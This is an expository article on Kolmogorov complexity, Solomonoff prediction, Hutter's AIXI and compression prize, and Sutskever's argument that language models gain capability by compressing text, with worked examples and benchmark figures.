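# Kolmogorov complexity and the claim that intelligence is compression

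## What Kolmogorov complexity measures

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. The object can be anything a computer can store, such as a novel, a photograph or a table of measurements, and the length measures how much information that one object contains. Three people developed the idea independently in the 1960s, and it led to a branch of mathematics called algorithmic information theory. It also underlies the claim that intelligence is compression. A program that predicts data well can also compress it well, and some researchers, including the computer scientists Marcus Hutter and Matt Mahoney, hold that intelligence is largely this one ability.

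The exact definition needs a universal machine, which is a computer that can simulate any other computer. With one such machine fixed and every object written as a string of bits, K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and halts. The conditional complexity K(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs y when given x as input. If x is last year's edition of an encyclopedia and y is this year's, K(y) is large and K(y|x) is small, since the program only has to list the changes.

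A program can print a million repeats of "01" with a loop. The loop takes a fixed number of bits, and the repeat count takes another 20, because 1,000,000 is a 20-bit number. Printing a billion repeats instead takes only ten more bits.

A million flips of a fair coin are at the other extreme. Almost certainly, no program much shorter than a million bits can print them, and about the best anyone can do is to store the flips in the program itself.

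The first million digits of π look like the coin flips. Each digit appears about a tenth of the time, and a reader who does not recognize the number will find no pattern in it. But a few lines of code can compute π to any number of places, so K is the length of that code plus 20 bits for the number of places. π therefore has low Kolmogorov complexity, like the repeats.

### Three authors and what they wanted

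Ray Solomonoff, an American trained in physics, was the first to measure complexity by program length, as a by-product of his work on prediction. He attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926–2009* (Gács and Vitányi, 2011) recounts that he posed the other participants the problem of predicting how a sequence continues from its beginning. He wanted a fully general theory of such inference. Bayes's rule is a way to revise probabilities in light of evidence, but it requires prior probabilities, and nobody had a general way to choose them. In a 1960 report, and then at length in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), Solomonoff proposed giving a sequence a high prior probability if a short program outputs it. The Solomonoff prior, which weights every program by 2 to the power of minus its length, developed from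 this proposal.

Andrei Kolmogorov, who gave probability theory its modern axioms in the 1930s, came to the subject from information theory. Claude Shannon's measure of information depends on the probabilities of all the messages a source might send, which suits a stream of congratulatory telegrams but is harder to apply to a single novel. In a 1965 paper, published in English as *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* (1968), Kolmogorov asked how much information *War and Peace* contains, and whether it makes sense to treat the novel as a draw from a set of "possible novels". He wanted to measure the information in an individual object, and how much one object tells us about another. Conditional complexity provides both measures. The information in x about y is K(y) − K(y|x), the number of bits that having x saves when describing y.

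Kolmogorov found that Shannon's rule for adding up the information in two things holds only approximately for his own measure. The complexity of the pair (x, y) equals K(x) + K(y|x), up to a term that grows with the logarithm of the quantities involved. It is easy to show that the pair's complexity is at most this sum, up to the logarithmic term. A program for x followed by a program that computes y from x outputs both, with a few extra bits to mark where the first program ends.

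Gregory Chaitin wrote *On the Length of Programs for Computing Finite Binary Sequences* (1966) as a student at the City College of New York, to define what it means for a sequence to have no pattern. He imagined a scientist who watches a system and writes down a 1 for each second in which it emits a ray of light and a 0 for each second in which it does not. If the only way to compute the record is to copy it from a table, the scientist has no theory. The shorter the program that computes the record, the more pattern the record has. Chaitin first measured programs by the number of internal states of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. In a second paper, in 1969, he measured them in bits on a universal machine.

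Chaitin learned of Kolmogorov's paper only after doing his own work. The measure is named after Kolmogorov, although he wrote in *Logical Basis for Information Theory and Probability Theory* (1968) that Solomonoff had published first, and that he himself had reached similar conclusions in 1963–64 without knowing of Solomonoff's work.

### Why the choice of machine matters little

K depends on which universal machine runs the programs, but by the invariance theorem, switching machines changes it by at most a constant that is the same for every x. If U and V are two universal machines, some program s makes U simulate V. If p is the shortest program that outputs x on V, then s followed by p outputs x on U. The complexity of x on U is therefore at most its complexity on V plus the length of s, which doesn't depend on x. The same argument with the machines swapped gives a bound in the other direction,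 so the two complexities differ by at most the length of the longer simulator.

*Around Kolmogorov complexity* (Shen, 2015) compares the trick to a self-extracting archive, a file that includes its own decompression program in case the recipient doesn't have one.

The theorem does not limit the size of the constant. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) points out that it can be large enough to outweigh the complexity of a short string. Kolmogorov accepted this and thought it meaningless to ask how much information a string like 0110 contains. But he guessed that reasonable choices of machine would give complexities that differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, which is negligible compared with the length of *War and Peace*. His guess depends on which machines count as reasonable, and the theorem does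 not specify that.

### Most strings have no short program

K(x) can never exceed the length of x by more than a constant, because a program can always contain x and print it. For most strings there is nothing much better, and a count of the available programs proves it. There are 2^n strings of n bits. For a string to shrink by more than 10 bits, it must have a program shorter than n − 10 bits, and the number of such programs is

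1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−11) = 2^(n−10) − 1.

Each program outputs at most one string, so fewer than one in 1,024 (2^10) n-bit strings can be compressed by more than 10 bits, and fewer than one in 2^100 by more than 100 bits. A sequence of a million coin flips therefore almost certainly has no short description.

So no compression program can shorten every file. Shen asks his readers why they would not buy software advertised as reducing any sufficiently long file to 90 percent of its size. Real compressors are useful because the files people keep, such as texts, pictures and records of measurements, are among the rare files that can be shortened.

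### No program can compute K

Running every program in order of length until one outputs x may never find the shortest program for x. Some programs run forever, and no general test can identify them in advance, so the search can get stuck on a short program that never finishes.

No program can compute K(x) for every string x. If one could, another program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first string x with K(x) > m. Such a string exists by the counting argument. This new program consists of a fixed part, c bits long, and the number m, which takes about log2 m bits. If m is much larger than c, the program is shorter than m bits, yet it outputs a string that has no program of m bits or fewer. This is a contradiction, so the program that computes K cannot exist.

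The argument resembles Berry's paradox, which concerns "the smallest positive integer that no English phrase of under a billion characters can define". That phrase is itself under a billion characters long, yet it appears to define the number. In *Information-Theoretic Computational Complexity*, Chaitin (1974) explains that Berry's version proves nothing definite because it is vague what it means for an English phrase to define a number. A program's output is exact, so the contradiction must refute one of the argument's assumptions.

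Chaitin's incompleteness theorem extends the limit from computing complexity to proving statements about it. For any formal system whose theorems are all true, there is a number c such that the system cannot prove "K(x) > n" for any string x and any n above c. Shen puts c at no more than about 100,000 for most natural choices of system and machine. A sequence of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity above 100,000, but ordinary set theory contains no proof that it does.

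K(x) can still be bounded from above. A compressed file together with its decompressor is a program that outputs the original, so K(x) is at most their combined length plus a constant. One can also run all short programs in parallel for longer and longer, keeping track of the shortest that has output x so far. Its length eventually reaches K(x), but there is no general way to tell when it has. Failure to compress a file any further is therefore weak evidence that it has no more pattern. For the digits of π, a compressor's bound can be far above K(x). Mahoney (2010), in *Data Compression Explained*, calculates that under a model in which all ten digits are equally likely, no code can do better than about 3.32 bits per digit. A million digits would then take about 3.32 million bits, although a few lines of code can produce them.

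Another drawback, which Kolmogorov called important, is that the measure ignores how long a program runs. An object can have a very short program that finishes only after a computation of, in his words, "a thoroughly unreal duration". He proposed studying a version that limits running time.

### From prediction to compression

A predictor gives a probability to each symbol that might come next. Recording an event of probability p takes −log2 p bits. An event of probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, because three bits can distinguish eight equally likely cases. An event of probability 1/1,024 takes 10 bits, and a certain event takes none. A message's code length is the total number of bits for its symbols. If the predictor gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three symbols that occurred, the code length is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits.

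Arithmetic coding turns this sum into an actual file. It represents a message as an interval between 0 and 1, and each symbol multiplies the interval's width by the probability the predictor gave that symbol. Suppose the message is ABC, and the predictor always gives A a probability of 1/2, B 1/4, and C and D 1/8 each.

1. Divide the interval from 0 to 1 in those proportions, in alphabetical order. A has the part from 0 to 1/2. The first letter is A, so keep that part.
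2. Divide what remains in the same proportions. B has the part from 1/4 to 3/8. Keep that.
3. Divide again. C has the part from 22/64 to 23/64.

The last interval is 1/64 wide, which is 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8. In binary, 22/64 is 0.010110, and every number whose binary expansion begins with those digits lies inside the interval (its upper edge excluded). The six bits 010110 are the compressed message. To decode it, the decoder runs the same predictor and makes the same divisions. The number 22/64 lies in A's part of the whole, then in B's part of A's part, then in C's part of B's part. The decoder also needs the length of the message, or an end marker, to stop at the right point.

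In the example, the file is exactly as long as the code length because all the probabilities are powers of two. When they are not, the edges of the interval may not line up with short binary fractions, and the file may be up to about two bits longer than the code length. This overhead occurs only once per message, whereas a code that gives each symbol a whole number of bits loses a little on average with every symbol. In Mahoney's example of equally likely digits, the best such code averages 3.4 bits per digit. Coding the digits in pairs or threes reduces this to 3.36 and 3.3253, still above the limit of 3.3219.

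The probabilities can change from one symbol to the next, because the decoder already has all the earlier symbols and can recompute the predictor's probabilities from them. Any predictor can therefore be used for compression, and better predictions make a smaller file. For a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, encoding with the right probabilities takes about 0.47 bits per flip on average, while treating the coin as fair takes a full bit.

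A predictor thus gives an upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity, equal to the code length it achieves plus the length of its own program and a constant for the decoder. In 1965, Kolmogorov cited experiments at Moscow State University in which people guessed how literary texts continued. He took the results, between 0.9 and 1.4 bits per letter, as upper estimates of the texts' complexity for someone who already knows the language.

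One can also use a compressor to make predictions, by treating a compressed length of L bits as a probability of 2^−L. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas, 2026) describes a classifier built this way. It compresses the training examples of each class, first alone and then with the new item appended, and assigns the item to the class where it adds the fewest bits.

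### Two-part descriptions

The predictor's own length must be counted. Otherwise, a predictor that contains the whole message could give every symbol a probability of 1 and achieve a code length of zero. Chaitin similarly argues that a scientific theory with as many bits as the observations it explains is useless because it is too ad hoc.

A two-part description states a model and then the data given that model, and its length includes both parts. For example, Kolmogorov's 1968 paper describes a string of zeros and ones by its length, the number of ones, and its place in a list of all strings with that length and that many ones. Suppose the string has 100 bits and the recipient already knows the length. Sending the raw string takes 100 bits. Stating the number of ones, which can be anything from 0 to 100, takes about 7 bits. If there are 90 ones, the list has some 17 trillion entries and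 the place in it takes 44 bits, for a total of about 51. If there are 52 ones, the place takes about 96 bits and the total is 103, slightly more than the raw string. Stating the bias therefore shortens the description in the first case but not in the second, and the comparison doesn't require choosing a threshold of statistical significance.

The minimum description length principle generalizes this. Under it, the best model in a set of candidates is the model H that minimizes L(H) + L(D|H), where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the model and L(D|H) is the number needed to encode the data D with the model's help. The statistician Jorma Rissanen introduced the principle and said he built on Solomonoff's work. Hurwitz and colleagues note that the rule agrees with Bayesian inference. If a model's prior probability is 2^−L(H), the model with the shortest total description is also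 the most probable one given the data. The principle can be used where K cannot, because the statistician chooses the set of models and the code for describing them. That choice is a judgment, and with little data it can determine the result, much as the choice of machine can for short strings.

Splitting the description also separates two kinds of information that K adds together, which *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) calls structural, or meaningful, information and random information. For the digits of π, the model generates every digit, so there is no random information. For a million flips of a fair coin, the model is a few bits meaning "fair coin", and the remaining million bits are noise. The coin flips have far higher Kolmogorov complexity than the digits of π, but they contain almost no structure to learn.

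## Hutter's case: ideal prediction, ideal agents and a compression prize

A two-part description uses a single model, whereas Solomonoff's method of prediction uses every model that fits the data and gives shorter ones more weight. Marcus Hutter built a theory of intelligence on this method. In his theory, the ideal predictor is also the ideal compressor, and the ideal agent combines that predictor with a planner.

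### Predicting with every program at once

Imagine a universal machine that reads its program from a series of fair coin flips. Any particular program of ℓ bits turns up with probability 2^(−ℓ). The Solomonoff prior of a string x is the probability that the machine's output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), where the sum runs over every program p whose output begins with x.

These programs need not halt, unlike those in the definition of K, because the data may continue forever. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1. This ratio is the share of the weight that belongs to programs whose output continues with a 1.

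Suppose x is 731,204 repeats of "01". A short program that prints "01" forever fits the data. A program that prints 731,204 repeats and then switches to something else also fits, but it has to contain the number 731,204, which takes about 20 more bits. Its weight is therefore about a millionth of the first program's, so the predictor is nearly certain that the next bit is 0, without being programmed to look for repetition.

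Solomonoff proved in 1978 how well this works. Suppose the data are binary and come from a source μ whose probabilities some program can compute. At each step, take the difference between the predicted probability of a 1 and the true one, and square it. The expected total of these squares, over an infinite sequence, is at most

(ln 2 / 2) · K(μ),

apart from a constant that depends on the machine. For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total is about 347. The predictor can expect to be off by 0.1 or more on at most some 34,700 occasions, however long the sequence runs.

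The proof uses a compression argument. One of the programs in the sum computes μ, so M(x) is at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ gives to x, again up to a constant factor. Coding with M instead of the true probabilities therefore takes at most about K(μ) extra bits in total, which are in effect the bits needed to learn the source from scratch. An error of size d in a binary probability adds at least 2d²/ln 2 bits on average, so the limit on extra bits also limits the total squared error.

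No program can compute M, for the same reason that none can compute K. Any computable predictor also falls short of M's guarantee, because a simple program can run that predictor and always output the bit to which it assigns the lower probability.

### AIXI adds planning

Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as an ideal agent for any computable environment. In each round it takes an action a, and the environment returns an observation o and a reward r. If the current round is t and the last is m, AIXI's action is

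aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(oₜrₜ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) (rₜ + … + rₘ) · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)).

The brackets after each max and Σ show what it ranges over. The last sum covers every program q that, given the actions a₁…aₘ, outputs exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. This is the Solomonoff prior again, except that the programs' outputs now depend on the agent's actions. Each program must reproduce everything that has happened so far, and the rest of its output is a possible future.

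The rest of the equation describes planning. The term rₜ + … + rₘ is the total reward from a possible future. AIXI takes the maximum at each of its turns because it controls its own actions. At each of the environment's turns, which it does not control, it adds up the possibilities, weighted by the programs that produce them.

Suppose only two programs fit the past, one of 10 bits and one of 12, and one round remains. The shorter program has four times the weight, and under it the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives nothing. Under the longer program, the left button gives nothing and the right button gives 5. The weighted rewards are 4 × 1 = 4 for left and 1 × 5 = 5 for right, so AIXI presses the right button, although it assigns an 80 percent probability to getting nothing. A compression test could measure how good the 80 percent prediction is, but not whether the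 agent then chooses correctly.

AIXI is uncomputable, but Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues built a reduced version in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011). They replaced the sum over programs with an existing compression algorithm, context tree weighting, and the exhaustive planning with a search through randomly sampled futures. The agent learned tic-tac-toe, a small form of poker and a simplified Pac-Man without being given the rules. AIXI's equation places the agent outside the world it predicts. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Alexander Meulemans, Hutter and colleagues studied agents that predict their own actions as part of that world.

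Shane Legg and Hutter turned the same ideas into a definition. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they described intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and gave it a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, the sum runs over all computable environments μ, and V is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, on a scale where it never exceeds 1. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction. The formula scores agents on reward rather than on compression, which enters the definition through the weights and through the prediction an agent needs to earn reward.

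### A badly chosen machine

By the invariance theorem, a bad choice of universal machine costs a predictor only a fixed number of bits, which the data eventually outweigh.

An agent has no such protection, as Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). For any computable way of behaving, such as always doing nothing, one can construct a universal machine on which a very short program describes a world that runs normally until the agent does anything else, after which all reward stops forever. AIXI on this machine gives that program almost all the weight, so it does nothing as long as doing nothing still promises some reward. It never discovers its mistake, because it can test the belief only by acting.

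The same construction undermines Υ as an objective scale. AIXI built on one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the weights come from another, and any computable policy, even a bad one, scores close to the maximum for some choice of machine.

An obvious reply is to use a natural machine and ignore the contrived ones, but "natural" is hard to define. Markus Müller (2010), in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to define it by how hard it is for other machines to simulate a given one, and proved that this approach could not remove the dependence on the choice of machine.

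In 2016, Leike, Hutter and two colleagues proposed exploration as a different remedy. Their agent picks one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the real one, and then picks again. Its expected performance approaches the best possible whichever machine it started with. But exploration is dangerous when mistakes can be irreversible. Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Hutter (2021) proved that, under an assumption about the true environment, any agent guaranteed to approach optimal behavior in this sense will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated.

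So the objection applies to Υ, and to AIXI as a uniquely correct agent. It matters much less for compressing a large file. A 100-kilobyte simulator would be about a thousandth of the best compressed size of a gigabyte of Wikipedia, and a contest can specify its machine in advance.

### A prize for compressing Wikipedia

Hutter launched such a contest in 2006. On the Hutter Prize website, titled *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, he writes: "While intelligence is a slippery concept, file sizes are hard numbers." To compress data, a program has to find regularities in it. Wikipedia covers much of human knowledge, so Hutter thinks the best possible program for compressing it would have to understand that knowledge.

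Matt Mahoney, who runs a related benchmark on the same text, came to the idea from language. *Large Text Compression Benchmark* gives the example of a speech recognizer, which has to treat "recognize speech" as a more likely phrase than "reckon eyes peach". Mahoney has also linked compression to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a written conversation. The probability of an answer given a question is the probability of the two together divided by the probability of the question. A program that could compute these probabilities for human conversation could answer as a person would, and it could also compress transcripts of conversations as well as possible. This argument assumes perfect prediction, so it doesn't establish how much more intelligent a real, imperfect program becomes for each byte it saves.

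The contest began with a €50,000 fund for compressing the first 100 million bytes of Wikipedia's text. Alexander Rhatushnyak won all four awards for that file, reducing its compressed size from Mahoney's baseline of 18.3 million bytes to 15.3 million by 2017. In 2020 Hutter raised the fund to €500,000 and switched to enwik9, the first billion bytes.

Under the Hutter Prize rules, an entry consists of a compressor and the self-extracting archive it produces, and the score S is their combined length. The archive has to reproduce enwik9 exactly, with no network access or outside files. Each program may use at most 10 GB of memory and 100 GB of disk, with no GPU, and must finish within a limit that works out to about 50 hours on one core of a test laptop. If L is the previous record, the award is

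€500,000 × (L − S) / L.

In February 2024, for example, Kaido Orav earned €6,911 for cutting the record by 1.38 percent, from 114,156,155 bytes to 112,578,322. The minimum improvement is 1 percent. Awards do not reduce the fund, entrants must publish their source code, and the public has at least 30 days to comment before Hutter pays. Awards can also include a bonus for the time since the previous record. Slashdot's *New Hutter Prize Winner* reported that a 60 percent bonus of this kind raised Artemiy Margaritov's 2021 award to €9,000.

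S includes the archive's decompressor because an entrant could otherwise hide the encyclopedia in it. The archive's length is therefore an upper bound on K(enwik9), up to the choice of machine.

In April 2026 the record was still the 110,793,128 bytes that Orav and Byron Knoll had reached in September 2024. The awards listed by then add up to €37,895. The total at the top of the prize page, €29,945, omits the latest one. In *Semi-automated Judging Assistant*, James Bowery (2026) has since described a tool for checking submissions and given a 30-fold rise in the rate of entries as one reason for it. He mentions no new winner.

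### Looser limits and online coding

Mahoney's benchmark also uses enwik9, but it has no prize money and accepts programs that exceed the prize's hardware limits. It counts the size of the compressed file and a zipped decompressor but not the separate compressor, so the prize's 2024 winner, fx2-cmix, has a slightly smaller total there.

| Program | Total size in bytes | How it predicts | Running time |
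|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 322,630,796 | repeated strings | under 2 minutes |
| fx2-cmix | 110,351,665 | context mixing | 3.1 days |
| cmix | 108,244,767 | context mixing | 7.2 days |
| nncp | 107,261,318 | Transformer | 2.8 days |
| tufazip | 105,388,353 | Transformer | about a week |

The times come from different machines. Context mixing runs many small predictors side by side and combines their probabilities, with weights that change as the program reads the file. A Transformer is the type of neural network used in modern language models.

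The nncp program led the table in March 2026. In September, *tufazip* (Tommy He, 2026) took second place with a smaller file than any in the March table, so the program ahead of it must have joined after March. By late November, a dozen compressors could beat tufazip, according to *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB with self-learning AI transformer* (Downing, 2026). All of them were hybrids that did not rely on a neural network alone.

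The network in tufazip has 163 million adjustable numbers, called weights. Even at one byte each, they would take 163 million bytes, more than the whole compressed file. Online coding avoids sending them:

1. The compressor and decompressor start with identical networks. He trained a smaller network in advance, squeezed it to 4.33 million bytes, and included it in the total. The program copies its two trained layers to fill the twelve layers of the full network.
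2. The compressor's network gives probabilities for the next piece of text, and arithmetic coding turns the actual piece into bits.
3. The compressor trains its network on text it has already encoded, which changes the weights.
4. The decompressor uses the same starting network to recover the text. It then trains on that text in exactly the same way, so its weights stay equal to the compressor's.

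The two copies have to agree exactly, since a small difference in a probability could garble everything after it. Decompression also takes as long as compression, because the decompressor has to repeat all the learning. Downing reports that each takes about a week on two Nvidia B200 GPUs.

The final size depends on the whole course of learning. Text that the network predicts badly at the start takes extra bits, which later improvement cannot recover, so a network that learns quickly produces a smaller file than one that reaches the same skill slowly. K(μ) has the same role in Solomonoff's theorem, as the penalty for not knowing the source at the start.

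### Too small for large models

Online coding lets a network of moderate size compete, but it does not help a large language model that has already learned from trillions of words, because its knowledge is in its weights, which count toward the size of the entry. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, gives an example. Suppose one model is a terabyte larger than another and predicts text better by 0.01 bits per byte. The extra terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so the better predictions make up for it only after 800 trillion bytes (800 TB) of text. On enwik9 the same improvement would save 1.25 million bytes. No model larger than the current record could win the prize, even if it predicted every character with certainty.

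According to the essay, the size rule is a sound defense against memorizing, but it excludes the huge models and training sets through which AI has advanced. The essay also argues that after 20 years the prize has had almost no visible influence on the field. A 2026 entry, *cmix-obias*, fits the essay's description of the contest. It descends from the 2024 winner, combines 15 optimizations that make the program 76 percent faster, and uses the time saved to run a larger neural component. Its pretrained part has only 23,002 bytes of weights.

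Alex Fraser (2026) argues in *The Hutter Prize*, a set of lecture slides, that deep understanding of a text adds more to a program's length than it saves in compressed data. Winning programs often exploit the file's XML markup and the conventions of Wikipedia articles instead. The changes in *fx2-cmix* include some language processing, such as identifying parts of speech, but also a new order for the articles and a transformation specific to Wikipedia. The rules allow a program to be tuned to enwik9 even if it fails on every other file.

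Markup also complicates comparison with people. The 2024 record is 0.89 bits per character, just under the 0.9 to 1.4 that Kolmogorov reported for people guessing literary texts, but those texts had no XML tags to make the task easier. Fraser concludes that nobody knows whether the winning programs are learning syntax, meaning or just formatting. Running them on a later copy of Wikipedia would show how much of their advantage is specific to one file. Scoring markup and prose separately would show more about what they are learning.

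The essay's proposed replacement would test programs on text written after they are submitted. Organizers would freeze each entry and run it on fixed hardware, with accelerators, to predict the edits people make to Wikipedia over the following months. Model size would not be penalized, because an entry cannot memorize text that has not been written yet. Each entry would also receive the current champion's predictions as input, and its score would be the number of bits it saves beyond them, so copying them would score zero.

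This would admit the models that matter most in current AI and remove the reward for tuning a program to one old file. It would also give up the link to Kolmogorov complexity, because a score that ignores the program's length no longer bounds the complexity of the data. Bowery describes the existing prize as a contest for people who are "skill-rich but cash-poor". Under the new rules, they could build on the champion's predictions, but they would be competing with laboratories that can train far larger models.

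## The case that language models become capable by compressing

Large language models are too big to win the Hutter Prize, but training one means minimizing a code length. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its training loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. With base-2 logarithms, this average is the code length in bits per token. Programmers usually use natural logarithms, which only rescale it.

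Suppose a model trains on 1.4 trillion tokens, sees each one once, and averages 2.6 bits per token over the whole run. Online coding then compresses the text to 1.4 trillion × 2.6 = 3.64 trillion bits, or 455 GB. At roughly four bytes per token, the original text is about 5.6 TB, twelve times as large. The weights add nothing to the total, because the decoder relearns them. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) points out that the total is proportional to the area under the training curve, the graph of the loss at each step.

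### Sutskever's argument

None of this explains why a model that predicts text should be good at anything else. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and at the time its chief scientist, took up the question in *An Observation on Generalization*, a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. In supervised learning, every training example comes with the right answer. Statistical theory guarantees that a model trained this way will make few errors on new data from the same source if it made few in training and had more training examples than adjustable parts. Sutskever knew of no such guarantee for unsupervised learning, where the data come without answers. Unsupervised learning cannot always work, since a model can learn nothing from a file of random bits.

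His answer starts with two datasets. X is a large body of unlabeled data, and Y is the data for the task one cares about. A good compressor should need no more bits to compress them together than to compress them separately, and any saving comes from structure they share. Substitution ciphers, which Sutskever mentioned in passing, are a simple example. If X is ordinary English and Y is English with the letters swapped according to a secret key, a compressor that detects the connection can encode the key in about 88 bits and then use what it learned about English from X to compress Y.

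The most that anyone could gain from X is given by K(Y|X), with the whole dataset X as the input. Let C be any method that compresses Y with the help of X. Then

K(Y|X) ≤ (size of Y as compressed by C) + (length of C's decompressor) + a constant,

which is the bound that any compressor puts on K, now with X as an extra input. If a rival's decompressor is 100 kilobytes long, the ideal compressor can lose to it by at most about 100 kilobytes, however large Y is. Sutskever calls this low regret. X may turn out to be useless for the task, but then nobody else could have profited from it either.

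A neural network can train on trillions of words but cannot take them all as input while it works on Y. Sutskever therefore considers compressing X and Y together. By Kolmogorov's addition rule, K(X,Y) equals K(X) + K(Y|X) up to a logarithmic term, so the shortest program for both datasets uses only about K(Y|X) bits for Y. For a trillion bits of data, the logarithm is about 40. Joint compression is also easy to set up, because a network can train on both datasets and minimize their total code length.

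A December 2025 note on the blog post *A Theory of Unsupervised Learning*, which explains the talk, calls the route through K(Y|X) "a bit backwards". The learner has observed both X and Y, so Solomonoff's method already favors the shortest program that outputs them together.

The last step in Sutskever's argument is that training a large network approximates the ideal compressor, which no computer can run. A network with many layers is a small computer, and its weights are the program. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, searches through these programs by repeatedly adjusting the weights slightly to lower the loss. Larger networks can run more programs, so Sutskever expects them to come closer to the ideal. He used the same idea to explain why new network designs seldom help much. The old design can usually simulate the new one. Transformers were an exception because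 the older recurrent networks had to fit everything they had read into a small memory.

Sutskever conceded that the behavior of GPT models has simpler explanations, so he looked for support in images. His example was iGPT, which The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning* also describes. OpenAI trained this Transformer in 2020 to predict the next pixel, and the researchers then fitted a linear classifier to its internal activity. The better the network predicted pixels, the better the classifier recognized objects. The classifier reached 96.3 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and training the whole network further on labeled pictures raised this to 99 percent. On the harder ImageNet, the classifier came close to matching the best unsupervised methods of the day. Sutskever acknowledged that his theory does not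 explain why a linear classifier is enough.

### The reading list

A reading list attributed to Sutskever suggests that he took this theory seriously well before the talk. The game programmer John Carmack said in Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A* that, while learning about AI, he asked Sutskever what to read and received "like 40 research papers" that would teach him "90% of what matters today". Turing Post dates the list to 2020 and quotes a February 2023 post in which Carmack said he had expected Sutskever to make it public by then.

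Sutskever has never published the list, according to Manning's *What Did Ilya See?*, the opening chapter of a book about it. The version in circulation comes from an OpenAI researcher who claimed to have compiled it, and Manning calls it a reconstruction that quickly drew almost a million views. Carmack's account is good evidence that a list existed, but the evidence for this version is much weaker. It has 27 items, well short of 40. None is later than 2020, which fits the date, but a careful guess could fit it too.

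One item is *Kolmogorov Complexity and Algorithmic Randomness* (2017), a textbook by Alexander Shen, Vladimir Uspensky and Nikolay Vereshchagin, with a note to read from page 434. The book covers the main theorems about K, the definition of randomness for a single sequence, the connection with Shannon's information theory, and applications elsewhere in mathematics. Page 434 appears to be in the last chapter, on algorithmic statistics. Manning's *Simplicity Hidden in Complexity* also has a heading for that topic.

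Algorithmic statistics asks what makes a model good for one particular string x. The model is a finite set A that contains x, and it fits well if x is a typical member of A. The measure of misfit is the randomness deficiency,

log2 |A| − K(x|A),

where |A| is the number of strings in A. It is the number of bits one can save by describing x in a cleverer way than by its place in a list of A's members. Take the 100-bit string with 90 ones from the discussion of two-part descriptions. As a member of the set of all 100-bit strings, it has a deficiency of at least about 49 bits, because some 51 bits are enough to describe it. As a member of the set of strings with exactly 90 ones, it most likely has almost none. The smaller set has captured the string's structure, and what remains is noise.

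The list also includes Peter Grünwald's tutorial on the minimum description length principle and Shane Legg's thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, which concerns ideal agents. In another paper on the list, *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp penalized a network for the number of bits needed to describe its weights.

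Manning guesses that Sutskever chose such works because he sees intelligence as a form of compression, which would fit the talk. The textbook contains the theory the talk relies on. But algorithmic statistics only defines the best model for a given dataset and has no practical method for finding it. In Sutskever's account, gradient descent is that method.

### Does gradient descent find short programs?

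Theorems support the argument's steps up to joint compression, but the step to real networks is an analogy, which Sutskever himself said works "if you squint hard enough".

One argument for this claim is that more settings of a network's weights compute a given simple function than a given complex one. Suppose the weights take up 10,000 bits. If a function depends on only 1,000 of those bits, the other 9,000 can have any values, so 2^9,000 settings compute it. Only 2^8,900 settings compute a function that depends on 1,100 bits. Choosing weights at random would therefore produce the simpler function 2^100 times as often. The Solomonoff prior likewise makes a program 2^100 times as probable as one that is 100 bits longer.

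However, gradient descent moves by small improvements from one starting point instead of choosing at random, so it can miss a simple function that no gradual path leads to. Parity is a standard example. The input is 100 bits, and the answer is 1 if a secret subset of about half of them contains an odd number of ones. The rule takes about 100 bits to state, and linear algebra can recover it from little more than 100 examples, but gradient descent from a random start has practically no chance of finding it. Even a guess that gets all but one member of the subset right predicts no better than a coin flip, so the loss provides almost no information about which way to move.

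Running time is another obstacle. A network does a limited amount of computation for each prediction, whereas a short program can run for any length of time. A few lines of code can print the digits of π, but a network trained on those digits would almost certainly give each new digit a probability of about a tenth. At best, then, training would favor small circuits, and some short programs have no equivalent small circuit.

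*A Theory of Unsupervised Learning* calls the question of whether gradient descent finds short programs "a complicated matter". In favor of gradient descent, the post cites its tendency to find smooth functions and the success of trained networks on new data. That success points to short programs only if one already accepts that short programs are the ones that generalize, so it isn't independent evidence for Sutskever's theory. Other researchers have tried the approximation in practice. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) uses a neural network as a stand-in for the best possible compressor on a set of visual puzzles.

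Without the last step, the guarantee of low regret applies only to the ideal compressor, not to real networks. Language models' capability might still be explained by a weaker claim, that training finds much of the structure text shares with other tasks and that models that compress better have found more of it. Experiments can test this claim without establishing which solutions gradient descent tends to find.

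### Compressing images and sound with a text model

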